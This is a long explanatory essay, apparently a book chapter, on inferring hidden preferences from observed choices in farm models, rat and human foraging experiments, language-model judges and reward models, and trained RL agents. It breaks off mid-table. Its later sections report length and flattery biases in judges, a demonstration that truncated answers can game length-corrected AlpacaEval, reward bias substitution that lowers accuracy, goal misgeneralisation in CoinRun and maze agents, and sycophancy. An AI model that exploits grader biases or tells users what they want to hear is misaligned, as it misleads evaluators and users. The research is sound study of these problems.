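Agricultural economists have a similar method that matches a farm's choices exactly. Their simplest farm model gives each crop a fixed profit per hectare and maximises total profit. If land is the only limit, the model puts every hectare under the most profitable crop. With extra limits, such as on labour or water, the plan includes more crops, but usually still fewer than real farms grow.

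Richard Howitt set out the usual repair in *Positive Mathematical Programming* (1995). The forecaster first caps each crop in the model at the area the farmer planted, and calculates how much profit one more hectare of each would add. If the farmer passed up that profit, the crop must have some cost that the model leaves out. The forecaster then removes the caps and adds a cost that rises with the area planted, chosen so that the model's solution matches the observed area. A rising cost is plausible because a farmer plants the best-suited fields first.

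Suppose a farmer has 100 hectares and plants half with wheat and half with barley. Wheat appears to earn 500 per hectare and barley 400, so the simple model plants only wheat. To make it stop at 50 hectares, the next hectare of wheat must carry a hidden cost of 100. If that cost is a straight line $a + bx$, where $x$ is the area of wheat, the base year requires only that

$$a + 50b = 100$$

This one equation has two unknowns, and the costs $2x$ and $75 + 0.5x$ both satisfy it. Suppose a higher price raises the profit on wheat by 20 per hectare. The farmer plants more wheat until the hidden cost reaches 120, so the area grows by $20/b$. The table includes a third explanation, that wheat can't grow on the same field two years running and so can cover at most half the farm.

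| Why the farmer plants only 50 hectares of wheat | Base year | Profit on wheat rises by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden cost of $2x$ | 50 hectares | 60 hectares |
| Hidden cost of $75 + 0.5x$ | 50 hectares | 90 hectares |
| Wheat can cover only half the farm | 50 hectares | 50 hectares |

A government planning a wheat subsidy would need to know whether the farmer will add 40 hectares or none, but it can't learn this from the base year. The base year determines the height of the hidden cost at one point but not its slope, and the forecast depends on the slope. Thomas Heckelei and Wolfgang Britz made this criticism in 2005 and returned to it with Zhang in 2012. A modeller who always starts the line at zero, as in the first row, will get a definite answer, but that answer comes from the convention rather than from the farmer's behaviour.

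The Mexican model was fitted to families who had faced different wages, whereas a farm model fitted to one year has data on only one set of prices. The Mexican data therefore showed how attendance changed with the cost of school, the same cost that the subsidy later changed. McFadden's commuters had also faced many different travel times and fares, and he forecast total use well. He predicted less well how people would reach the stations, perhaps because trips to a bus stop were a poor guide.

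Heckelei and his co-authors recommend fitting the model to several years. Suppose that in another year wheat earned 510 and everything else was the same. The first explanation in the table implies 55 hectares of wheat, the second 70 and the third 50, so the area the farmer planted would distinguish between them. The gap in profit between wheat and barley must vary between years, because ten years with the same gap would be no more useful than one. Farmers also plant before they know the price at harvest, so the modeller has to estimate what they expected to earn.

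With only one year of data, the modeller can take the slope from outside research on how farmers respond to prices. If studies of similar farms find that this rise in profit increases the area of wheat by a fifth, the slope must be 2, and the base year determines the rest of the curve. The model still matches the base year exactly, but its forecast can only be as good as the outside estimate, which may come from farms with different soil or rotation rules.

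## Laboratory foraging tasks: rival explanations of staying too long

Economists often have to wait for a price or a policy to change before they can tell one hidden cost from another, but laboratory researchers can make the change themselves. They have done this to study why rats and people gathering food or money tend to stay too long in a place where the supply is running out.

### When to leave a patch

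Ecologists call a place where food is concentrated a *patch*. A patch yields less as the animal eats from it, but moving to a fresh one takes time. According to Eric Charnov's 1976 *marginal value theorem*, an animal gets the most food per minute if it leaves when the patch's yield per minute falls to the average for the whole environment, counting travel time.

Take a rat that presses a lever for drinks of sugar water. The first drink is 90 microlitres and each one after that is 8 smaller. The rat can press every 10 seconds, and moving to a fresh lever takes another 10. If it takes $n$ drinks from every patch, its average intake per second is

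$$\rho(n) = \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n}{10n + 10}$$

where $r_1$ is the size of the first drink, and so on. Four drinks give it 312 microlitres in 50 seconds, or 62.4 every 10 seconds. The fifth drink would be only 58, so the rat should leave. If travel took 30 seconds, the average would be lower and the rat should stay for six drinks.

Kane, Bornstein and colleagues (2019), in *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, tested eight rats on tasks like this. As the theorem predicts, the rats stayed longer when the drinks were larger and when travel took longer. But they stayed too long, by an estimated 2.0 to 4.4 drinks per patch, depending on the experiment. The largest figure comes from an experiment that included the patch just described, so those rats took roughly twice as many drinks as they should have.

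In *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, Nonacs surveyed 26 studies and found that animals stayed too long fairly consistently. He took this as a sign that the marginal value theorem's simplifying assumptions bias its predictions. In *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils*, however, the gerbils did not stay too long, although some of the people did.

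### Five explanations for six drinks

The theorem uses food per minute as a proxy objective, and researchers have proposed several terms to correct it, each reflecting a possible reason the rat stays too long. The rat may dislike leaving, be impatient, or be unsure what other patches hold. It may also underestimate how long it waits after each drink, or value a large drink less per drop than a small one.

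Suppose a rat takes six drinks from the patch in the example instead of four. Each explanation can account for this with a term of the right size, as the table shows. The last two columns give the number of drinks each explanation then predicts after a change in the task.

| Why the rat stays | Size that gives six drinks | Drinks, waits and travel time all doubled | Four seconds of each wait moved before the drink |
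|---|---|---|---|
| It dislikes leaving | Leaving feels like losing 100 microlitres | 5 | 6 |
| Large drinks are worth less per drop | A drink of $r$ microlitres has value $r/(r+40)$ | 7 | 6 |
| It misjudges the wait after a drink | $t$ seconds feel like $\sqrt{t}$ seconds | 7 | 5 |
| It is impatient | 35% of its valuation halves with every 5 seconds of delay; the rest ignores delay | 7 | 5 |
| It is unsure about other patches | It counts on only 75% of the true average | 6 | 6 |

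Neither change affects how much food the rat can get per minute, so by the theorem it should still leave after four drinks. Moving the wait separates the explanations, whereas counting more drinks from the original patch would not. A dislike of leaving, for example, depends on the size of the drinks and the total time. Neither has changed, so no dislike, however large, can make the rat leave earlier when part of the wait comes before the drink. This failure is much more serious than a poor fit, which a different size of dislike might correct.

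### Moving the wait

Kane and colleagues ran both experiments, with slightly different numbers. They trained the rats for five days on each version of a task, then tested them for another five. When they doubled the drinks, waits and travel time, the rats stayed for 1.9 more drinks.

In the second experiment, each press took 15 seconds in total. In one version, the drink came immediately and a wait of about 13 seconds followed. In the other, the rat waited 3 seconds for the drink and about 10 seconds after it. The rats left 2.3 drinks earlier when the drink was delayed. Neither a dislike of leaving nor the diminishing value of large drinks can explain this difference, although Kane and colleagues accept that both may contribute to staying too long.

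The experiments did not test whether uncertainty about other patches made these rats stay too long, but it seems unlikely to be the main cause. Most of the experiments had only one kind of patch at a time, and after five days of training the rats had little left to be unsure about.

The remaining explanations are impatience and misjudged waits. Impatience is a preference, while misjudging a wait is an error, and proofs about imperfect agents show that preferences and errors can be impossible to tell apart from behaviour alone. In earlier studies, animals became less impatient when experimenters marked the end of the wait with a signal or a small reward, which suggests that misjudgement was part of the cause.

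Kane and colleagues tested another eight rats with a wait of either 3 or 12 seconds after each drink. The rats left 1.4 drinks earlier when the wait was longer, so they noticed it. If they had underestimated the wait, they should have overstayed more when it was 12 seconds, but the amount they overstayed did not differ significantly between the two waits. Kane and colleagues count this against misjudgement. However, they also predicted that impatient rats would overstay more with the longer wait, so the result doesn't clearly favour impatience. With only eight rats, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference.

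The argument for impatience therefore rests more on how well the models fit. Kane and colleagues compared ten, and the best overall was *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward $r$ that arrives after $t$ seconds is worth

$$\left[\omega e^{-\beta t} + (1-\omega)e^{-\delta t}\right] r$$

The first part, with weight $\omega$, shrinks quickly with delay at rate $\beta$, and the second shrinks slowly at rate $\delta$. This model had four free parameters while most of its rivals had two, but the comparison included a penalty for the extra parameters.

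However, they fitted every model separately to each experiment. A rat's impatience could therefore differ between the experiment that varied travel time and the one that changed when the wait came, so the good fits don't show that a single level of impatience can account for all the experiments.

### From foraging to a choice between two levers

A stricter test is to fit the penalty in one task and use it to predict behaviour in another. Earlier researchers tried this by measuring animals' impatience in *delay-choice tasks*, where an animal chooses between a small reward soon and a larger one later. Animals usually seem very impatient in these tasks, so the fitted models predicted that the animals would stay in patches even longer than they did.

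Kane and colleagues gave a delay-choice task to the eight rats from the last experiment. One lever delivered 40 microlitres after 1 second, and the other delivered 40, 80 or 120 after 1 to 6 seconds. In one version, choosing a longer delay meant less food per minute. In the other, a shorter wait after the drink offset the longer delay. The rats chose the second lever less often as its delay grew in both versions, but the effect was more than a third weaker when the total time was offset. The rats were therefore impatient even when waiting didn't reduce their food per minute, but they didn't ignore the time after the drink.

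Quasi-hyperbolic discounting also fitted best on this task. A model in which all long delays feel shorter than they are came second for foraging, but did worse here than the models of misjudged waits. A dislike of leaving could not explain behaviour on this task, because there was no patch to leave.

Kane and colleagues then used the discounting model they had fitted to each rat in one task to predict its behaviour in the other, re-estimating only the noise and testing on data left out of the fitting. For three of the eight rats, parameters fitted to foraging predicted the lever choices better than parameters fitted to the lever choices themselves. Parameters fitted to the lever choices predicted foraging worse than parameters fitted to foraging for all eight rats, and implied less overstaying than the rats showed.

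Kane and colleagues conclude that the foraging model generalised well, which seems to overstate their results. The shape of the penalty carried over, but its size carried over only for some rats and in one direction. They didn't test whether the other models' fitted sizes carried over, so it is also unclear whether a different explanation would have done better.

### Mining imaginary planets

Harhen and Bornstein (2022), in *Overharvesting in human patch foraging reflects rational structure learning*, point out that the theorem assumes an animal already knows its environment, but real foragers have to learn what it contains. They tested whether uncertainty during this learning could explain why people stay too long.

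Their volunteers mined imaginary planets for gems in five blocks of six minutes. The first dig on each planet gave about 100 gems. After that, each dig gave on average 20% of the previous amount on a poor planet, 50% on a neutral one and 80% on a rich one. Travel took much longer than digging. The next planet was the same type 80% of the time, but nobody told the volunteers about the types or how often they changed.

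Harhen and Bornstein recruited 176 people online and excluded 60, mostly for failing checks on their understanding or attention, or for unusually short or long stays. Excluding people for how long they stayed may change the size of the effect in a study of overstaying. The remaining 116 people overstayed on poor and neutral planets but left rich ones at about the right time. They also overstayed less in the last two blocks than in the first two, as expected if they were learning.

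In Harhen and Bornstein's model, a person sorts planets into types while playing, without knowing in advance how many types there are. The person leaves when another dig is worth less than

$$V_{\text{leave}} = \frac{\text{gems so far}}{\text{time so far}} \times t_{\text{dig}} \times \gamma$$

where $t_{\text{dig}}$ is the time a dig takes and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$, this is the theorem's rule applied to the person's own average. The model lowers $\gamma$ when the person is unsure which type of planet they are on, so they stay longer. The last row of the earlier table works the same way, except that its 75% is fixed.

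The researchers could test this because the task included rare switches to another type of planet, which should make people less sure. On poor and neutral planets, people overstayed more after a switch, but across all planets the difference was smaller and not quite statistically significant. People also took longer to decide after a switch, which is a useful extra check because the researchers hadn't fitted the model to decision times.

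But a switch changes expectations as well as certainty. Someone who reaches a poor planet after several rich ones may stay because they expect it to last, without feeling unsure. An experimenter could separate the two by announcing each planet's type on arrival and checking whether the effect of a switch disappears.

Harhen and Bornstein also compared their model with two others on stays they had left out of the fitting. Their model's average error score was 16.6. A model that learns the value of staying by trial and error, without sorting planets into types, scored 22.5, and one that applies the theorem with a single depletion rate scored 32.3. Their model was the best of the three for 64% of people.

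The trial-and-error model included ordinary discounting of future rewards, but the comparison left out the two-part discounting that best explained the behaviour of Kane's rats. The comparison therefore can't show whether uncertainty explains human overstaying better than this kind of impatience does. The two explanations may also overlap, because Kane and colleagues cite theories in which impatience arises from uncertainty about distant rewards.

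### Later tests and other settings

In *Structure Inference in Complex Environments Improves From Childhood to Adulthood*, Harhen, Budiono and colleagues (2026) gave a similar game to 252 people aged 8 to 25. Younger players left planets sooner. In the fitted model, they did so because they treated all planets as one type, which makes rich planets seem likely to run out faster than they do. Players of all ages responded to uncertainty. These results support the model, but comparing ages gives weaker evidence than an experimental change, because children differ from adults in many ways.

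The theorem also reduces the rest of the environment to a single average. In *Model-based planning in structured foraging environments* (Zalabak, Bustamante and Kool, 2026), people deciding whether to leave considered the value of the other patches they could go to.

Average lengths of stay are weak evidence for any of these models. Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026), in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, reanalysed Kane's travel-time experiment and two experiments with people. They used a model in which leaving is partly random and more likely as the yield drops. The model can reproduce the animals' average stays, but with different parameter values it reproduces the theorem's ideal stays just as well.

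Scholey and colleagues therefore looked at how much the stays varied. In the rat task, the model predicted more variable stays when travel was short, even though the stays were shorter, and the rats showed the same pattern. This comparison uses variability that the averages don't show, but it isn't an independent test, because the researchers had fitted the model to the same stays.

These experiments cover a narrow range of conditions. Kane's rats were hungry, faced no predators or rivals, and had a longest programmed delay of 30 seconds. A discounting curve that fits delays of a few seconds could have almost any shape over several hours. *Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats* suggests that rats may overstay partly because they are pursuing more than food, and calls for experiments that vary food together with other things that matter to them.

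Garcia and Wikenheiser (2025), in *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, show why it helps to vary two factors at once. Their rats moved between a patch with steady rewards and one with variable rewards, and both patches gave the same amount of food on average. The rats spent more time in the steady patch when travel was short, but divided their time equally when it was long. A forecaster who fitted a risk penalty to the short-travel case would wrongly predict that the rats would still favour the steady patch when travel was long.

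## Language-model judges that favour long answers

A language model that grades other models' answers is easier to study than a rat at a lever, because a researcher can show the model a short and a long version of the same answer and see which one it picks. Such graders are learned agents, and many of them favour long answers, although nobody intended this. Here the omitted factor is the grader's own preference for length, which researchers can measure once they suspect it.

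### How language models grade answers

Developers often need to compare models on requests that have no answer key, such as writing a letter. Human comparison is slow and expensive, so developers show the request and two answers to a strong language model, called the *judge*, and ask which is better. They assume that the verdict depends on quality, so quality is the proxy objective.

A *reward model* does a similar job during training. It gives each answer a numerical score, and its developers fit it to people's comparisons of pairs of answers. They usually assume that these comparisons follow logit choice, with each answer's score as its value. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. A reward model that overrates length can therefore make other models write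 needlessly long answers, whereas a judge with the same bias produces a misleading ranking.

Such preferences may start with the human comparisons. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset behind many reward models. When only one of two answers used list-style formatting, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Reward models seem to exaggerate such tendencies. In test pairs covering length, formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, the average correlation of these features was +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

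### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval automatically tests language models on 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average probability is the model's *win rate*. AlpacaEval's creators at first did not correct for the judge's preference for longer answers, because the data they had analysed showed similar biases in people. Developers could therefore raise a model's win rate by making its answers longer.

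Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fitted the judge's verdicts with

$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\!\left[(\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right]$$

The logistic function turns the sum in brackets into a probability. The first term is the general difference in strength between the tested model $m$ and the baseline $b$. The second is the length term, where $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length, and $\phi$ is the fitted weight. Because $\tanh$ levels off, the first few hundred extra words matter more than the next few hundred. The last term accounts for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of each instruction. Dubois and colleagues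 get the corrected win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the resulting probabilities.

Suppose all instructions are equally difficult. On half of them, a new model's answers are as long as the baseline's and win 40% of the time. On the other half, they are 400 words longer and win 60% of the time. The raw win rate is 50%. In the regression, a length term of 0.81 accounts for the gap between the halves. Setting that term to zero gives a corrected win rate of 40%.

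On the real leaderboard in March 2024, Claude 3 Opus wrote answers about a third shorter than the baseline's, and the correction raised its win rate from 29.0% to 40.4%. The models that lost most were open-source ones trained with human feedback. Dubois and colleagues suggest that their developers may have been exploiting the judge's preference for length.

Models were also told to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows the baseline model's win rates with these instructions against its own ordinary answers.

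| Instruction about length | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Give as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 51.6% |

The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the gain could be partly luck (p = 0.07).

The correction also created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the short answers' losses to length and predicted that the model would often win at equal length, so the correction raised its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Mildly restricting the size of the length coefficient $\phi$ reduced the win rate to 12.2% and hardly affected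 entries that had not been manipulated.

### The same regression on human votes

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A logistic regression turns the votes into a score for each model. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, added four style features to this regression: answer length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. It measured each feature as the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, so 20 extra words matter more in a 40-word answer than in a 520-word one. This correction uses the same weights for all models, whereas AlpacaEval's fits a length weight for each model.

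Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose to 0.111. Answers with more lists also tend to be longer, so this is the omitted-variable bias described in the first section. With all four features in the regression, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

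It is less clear that human votes need correcting, because voters who like long, well-formatted answers may simply be saying what they want. LMSYS acknowledges that what counts as a distortion is partly a matter of interpretation, and its post gives the rankings both with and without the adjustment. Other leaderboards have taken up the idea, including the one in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). Chatbot Arena's operators later extended it to emojis and emotional tone in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

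### When a longer answer is better

Long answers are sometimes better because they contain more. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where explaining each step can make an answer both longer and more accurate. If the regression doesn't measure this extra quality separately, the length term includes its effect, and setting the term to zero removes that effect from the score.

In the example with the 400 extra words, those questions may have needed a worked explanation, which the new model gave. The judge's verdicts and the raw win rate of 50% would then be right. The instruction term helps only if models in general do unusually well or badly on those questions.

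Dubois and colleagues can point to better agreement with human votes, which suggests that AlpacaEval had been rewarding length more than people do. It doesn't suggest that the right reward for length is zero. Voters on Chatbot Arena also favour longer answers, so a ranking can match theirs and still overrate length.

A better reply is to run experiments that change length without changing content. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to be wordier, then rewrite them again without the padding, so that both versions had been rewritten. They compared models' choices between the two versions with the majority choice of three people. The models picked the wordier version 60.1% of the time and disagreed substantially with people over length. An experiment like this measures the effect of padding, not the effect of a useful explanation.

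*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the objection more directly, using school maths problems with known answers. Five reward models were given an incorrect solution of about 180 words and a correct one of either about 170 or about 480 words. An older model chose the correct solution more often when it was long. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected the training data to remove a bias towards length, chose it less often when it was long, sometimes scoring the short wrong answer above it. The correction for length had overshot and reduced their accuracy, as the objection predicts.

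### Other biases, and where the pressure goes

Length is one of several such preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that judges chose the more flattering of two answers about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Fein and colleagues took questions that reward models could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. They also tended to mark down correct answers that expressed uncertainty. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also reports preferences for exclamation marks and paragraph breaks.

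Models may also favour their own writing. Dubois and colleagues found that Mistral Large's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 45.5% when Mistral Large was the judge and 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. But Mistral Large also gave the other models higher win rates, so only part of the difference can be favouritism towards itself. It still ranked itself below GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' scores depend slightly on how closely an answer resembles the style of particular language models.

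Correcting one of these preferences can make another worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra examples in which an answer with an unwanted feature lost to a better one. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had already favoured formatting about as much as people did, and flattery less, so training them against both features increased the disagreement.

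The effect can also spread to a feature that the correction didn't target. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with a penalty on length:

$$\text{corrected score} = \text{reward model's score} - \lambda \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 8 shortened the average answer from 204 tokens (words or parts of words) to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions and its tendency to give in to users didn't change.

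Lamparth and colleagues explain that expressions of doubt take up words and reward models already score them lower, so a length penalty further trains the model to drop them. They call this *reward bias substitution*. Some of the accuracy may have been lost simply because shorter answers leave less room for working. Either way, the penalty was the cause, because training without it left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

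They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that moves it elsewhere, even if the score uses the true quality of every answer. The difference appears only in the answers a model writes after training on the corrected reward. Developers therefore need to train a model, or at least select its highest-scoring answers, and then check quality and other features such as confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published works on corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed reported enough to show that a bias had gone.

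### Correcting afterwards or during training

A leaderboard can correct its scores after the judge has given its verdicts. This doesn't change the judge or the models being ranked, so it works even when the judge is a commercial model that outsiders can't retrain. Anyone can compare the scores with and without the correction. A developer who wants a better reward model can retrain it, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, or correct its scores instead.

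Fein and colleagues tried to correct reward models' length bias without retraining them. They found the average difference between a model's internal activity on long and short correct answers, then removed that component before the model produced its score. This reduced the older model's preference for long answers and the newer models' preference for short ones. When they used the corrected scores to pick the best of 64 answers to each maths problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same method couldn't stop reward models agreeing with users' mistakes without also making them agree less when users were right.

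However, correcting scores afterwards does not always remove length bias and can make it stronger. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that adjusts scores according to the overall relation between length and reward. Across all AlpacaEval questions, the average strength of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But choosing the best answer means comparing answers to the same question, and in those comparisons the four newer reward models tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction. Three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On maths problems, all five models tended to score longer answers higher after the correction.

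*Misaligned by Design* (2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Autor, Caplin and colleagues, directly compares the two approaches outside language models. It studies programs that classify images when some mistakes matter more than others. Missing a case of pneumonia on a chest X-ray, for example, might be 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Engineers often build this ratio into training because they assume that a program learns best from the objective its users care about. Autor and colleagues call this assumption the "aligned learning premise".

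The alternative is to train the program without the ratio and adjust its probabilities afterwards. If $q$ is the unadjusted probability of pneumonia and there are only two possible diagnoses, the adjusted figure is

$$\frac{99q}{99q + (1-q)}$$

so a 5% probability becomes 84%. Autor and colleagues tested both approaches on chest X-rays and on standard sets of everyday pictures, and scored them by the weighted objective itself. Adjusting afterwards gave lower average losses in every case, by 7% for pneumonia and 27% for pictures of cats. The final classifications improved less, and for two of the lung and heart conditions they didn't improve on average at all.

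Their explanation is that a program trained with the ratio can do fairly well by assigning a high probability of pneumonia to almost every X-ray, so it gains little from learning to tell the X-rays apart. By analogy, developers should first fit a reward model to human comparisons as accurately as they can, then remove its preference for length.

However, Autor and colleagues didn't test judges or reward models, and their problem is easier in several ways. Their ratio is a number the users have already chosen to express what they want, whereas a length correction has to estimate a preference that nobody wants, and the estimate may include some of the preference for quality. Their images have labels that show whether a classification is right, but the quality of a letter has no such label. The X-rays also stay the same whatever the program learns, whereas a language model trained on a corrected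 score starts to write different answers, which the correction was never fitted to.

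## Preferences fitted to the choices of trained models

Researchers could measure the judges' preference for length because someone had already suspected it. With most learned agents, nobody knows which preferences to look for, so the obvious proxy objective is the training reward. But several goals may earn the same reward in training, and the agent may have acquired any of them.

### The agent that ignored the coin

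The best-known example comes from the video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its trainers rewarded.

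A forecaster who assumed the agent wanted the coin would have predicted its behaviour in training very well, leaving no errors to fit a penalty to. In the example of the two roads, the traffic count at least showed that something was missing.

The agent might also have been heading for the wall behind the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. It passed through all 114 times it reached the wall, which suggests that it had learned to move right. Training had also produced a second network that estimates the remaining reward, and its estimates were highest at the wall. A forecaster who treated those estimates as the agent's preferences would have predicted that it would stop there.

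The two goals don't have to match perfectly in training. In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers tested the agent on levels with twice as many keys as chests, it didn't go straight to the last chest, but first went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

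Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent reportedly learned the right goal by continuing to train in the changed levels, without any information about reward there. All these remedies need levels in which the coin and the end of the level are in different places.

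### Predicting a route through a maze

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find cheese in mazes. During training, one network always had the cheese in the 5-by-5 block of squares in the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, this network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to predict which it would do.

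Mini and colleagues used about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a *decision square*. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They fitted a logistic regression with three predictors: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. All three weights were negative, so the network was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these distances was longer.

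| Predictors | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None; always predict that the network reaches the cheese | 71.4% |
| All three distances | 82.4% |
| Without the distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without the steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight line from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |
| Three more distances added | 84.1% |

The straight-line distance from the decision square is the surprising predictor, because an agent that wants cheese quickly and can't walk through walls should count steps. Mini and colleagues infer that the network is drawn to cheese that looks close, but the evidence for this is weak. Straight-line distance and step count from the decision square are strongly correlated, and dropping either one lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point. They also describe the weight on straight-line distance as stable in sign, yet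 in their tables it is negative with three predictors and positive with six. Across 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, it was negative for nine, zero for three and positive for one.

The three-predictor regression was wrong in more than one in six mazes. It also allowed only two outcomes, cheese or no cheese, although the network sometimes reached neither the cheese nor the corner. Mini and colleagues checked the regression on held-out mazes, but these were of the same kind as the mazes used for fitting, so they did not test it in a changed setting.

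They got stronger evidence by changing values inside the network. Of the 128 groups of values at one stage of the network, 11 tracked the position of the cheese. Replacing these with values from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the network's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the replacement changed the move in only 11%. Editing a single value could often send the network to a chosen spot. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese.

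### How kind to be about a bad cake

Language models make it possible to study richer choices. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, estimated how models balance honesty against kindness, using a theory of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. In each story, someone asks for an opinion on something they have made, such as a cake, which the speaker privately rates from one to five stars. The language model picks one of eight replies. The theory says that the probability of reply $u$ when the private rating is $s$ is

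$$P(u \mid s) \propto \exp\!\big(\alpha\,[\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}}(u,s) + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}(u)]\big)$$

This is logit choice with three fitted weights $\omega$, where a higher $\alpha$ means less noise. The informational value $U_{\text{inf}}$ is the log probability that the listener guesses the true rating. The social value $U_{\text{soc}}$ is the average number of stars the listener will infer. The presentational value $U_{\text{pre}}$ measures how clearly the reply shows the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project.

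Suppose a cake deserves one star, and ignore the presentational value.

| Reply | Chance that the listener guesses one star | Stars the listener infers | Best reply when information has |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 80% | 1.2 | 70% of the weight |
| "Not amazing" | 25% | 2.5 | 50% of the weight |
| "Amazing" | 1% | 4.9 | 30% of the weight |

Murthy and colleagues fitted the theory to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The balance that a model projects, from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information), was about 0.2 higher for versions that reason before answering. For Google and OpenAI, however, the reasoning and non-reasoning versions were different models, so reasoning may not have caused the difference.

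Instructions to be informative or to make someone feel good changed the weights in sensible directions, which is some evidence that the weights measure what they should. The changes were much larger than in people given the same goals. Models told to make someone feel good had a high presentational weight but low weights on information and the listener's feelings. Murthy and colleagues proposed this pattern as a sign of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, but had not yet tested it on models deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

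On replies left out of the fitting, the average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights. Random weights are a weak baseline. These replies also came from the same task as those used for fitting, so the check can't show whether a model that is too kind about cakes will also be too kind about a business plan. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that theories like this don't easily extend to open-ended conversation.

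### Recovering a reward that is already known

The cake study had no true weights to compare its estimates with. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, avoided this problem by starting with a known reward. They trained four small language models to write less abusive text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward from 20,000 pairs of texts. Each pair had one text from the model before training and one from after, and they assumed the later text was better.

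Patel and colleagues' method, *failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning*, focuses on pairs where the fitted reward is wrong or scores the two texts almost equally. It adds a correction term to the reward for these "failures" and requires a larger gap between the two scores. They prove that this leaves fewer rewards that fit. But the proof does little to solve the identification problem, because multiplying every score by the same number greater than one also widens the gaps without changing which texts score higher.

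The table compares three versions of the method on pairs from one of the models. The middle column shows how well the reward separates better texts from worse ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The last column gives the distance from the true reward after removing differences in scale and starting point, so 0 is a perfect match.

| Version, all using logit choice | Separates the texts | Distance from the true reward |
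|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 0.885 | 0.709 |
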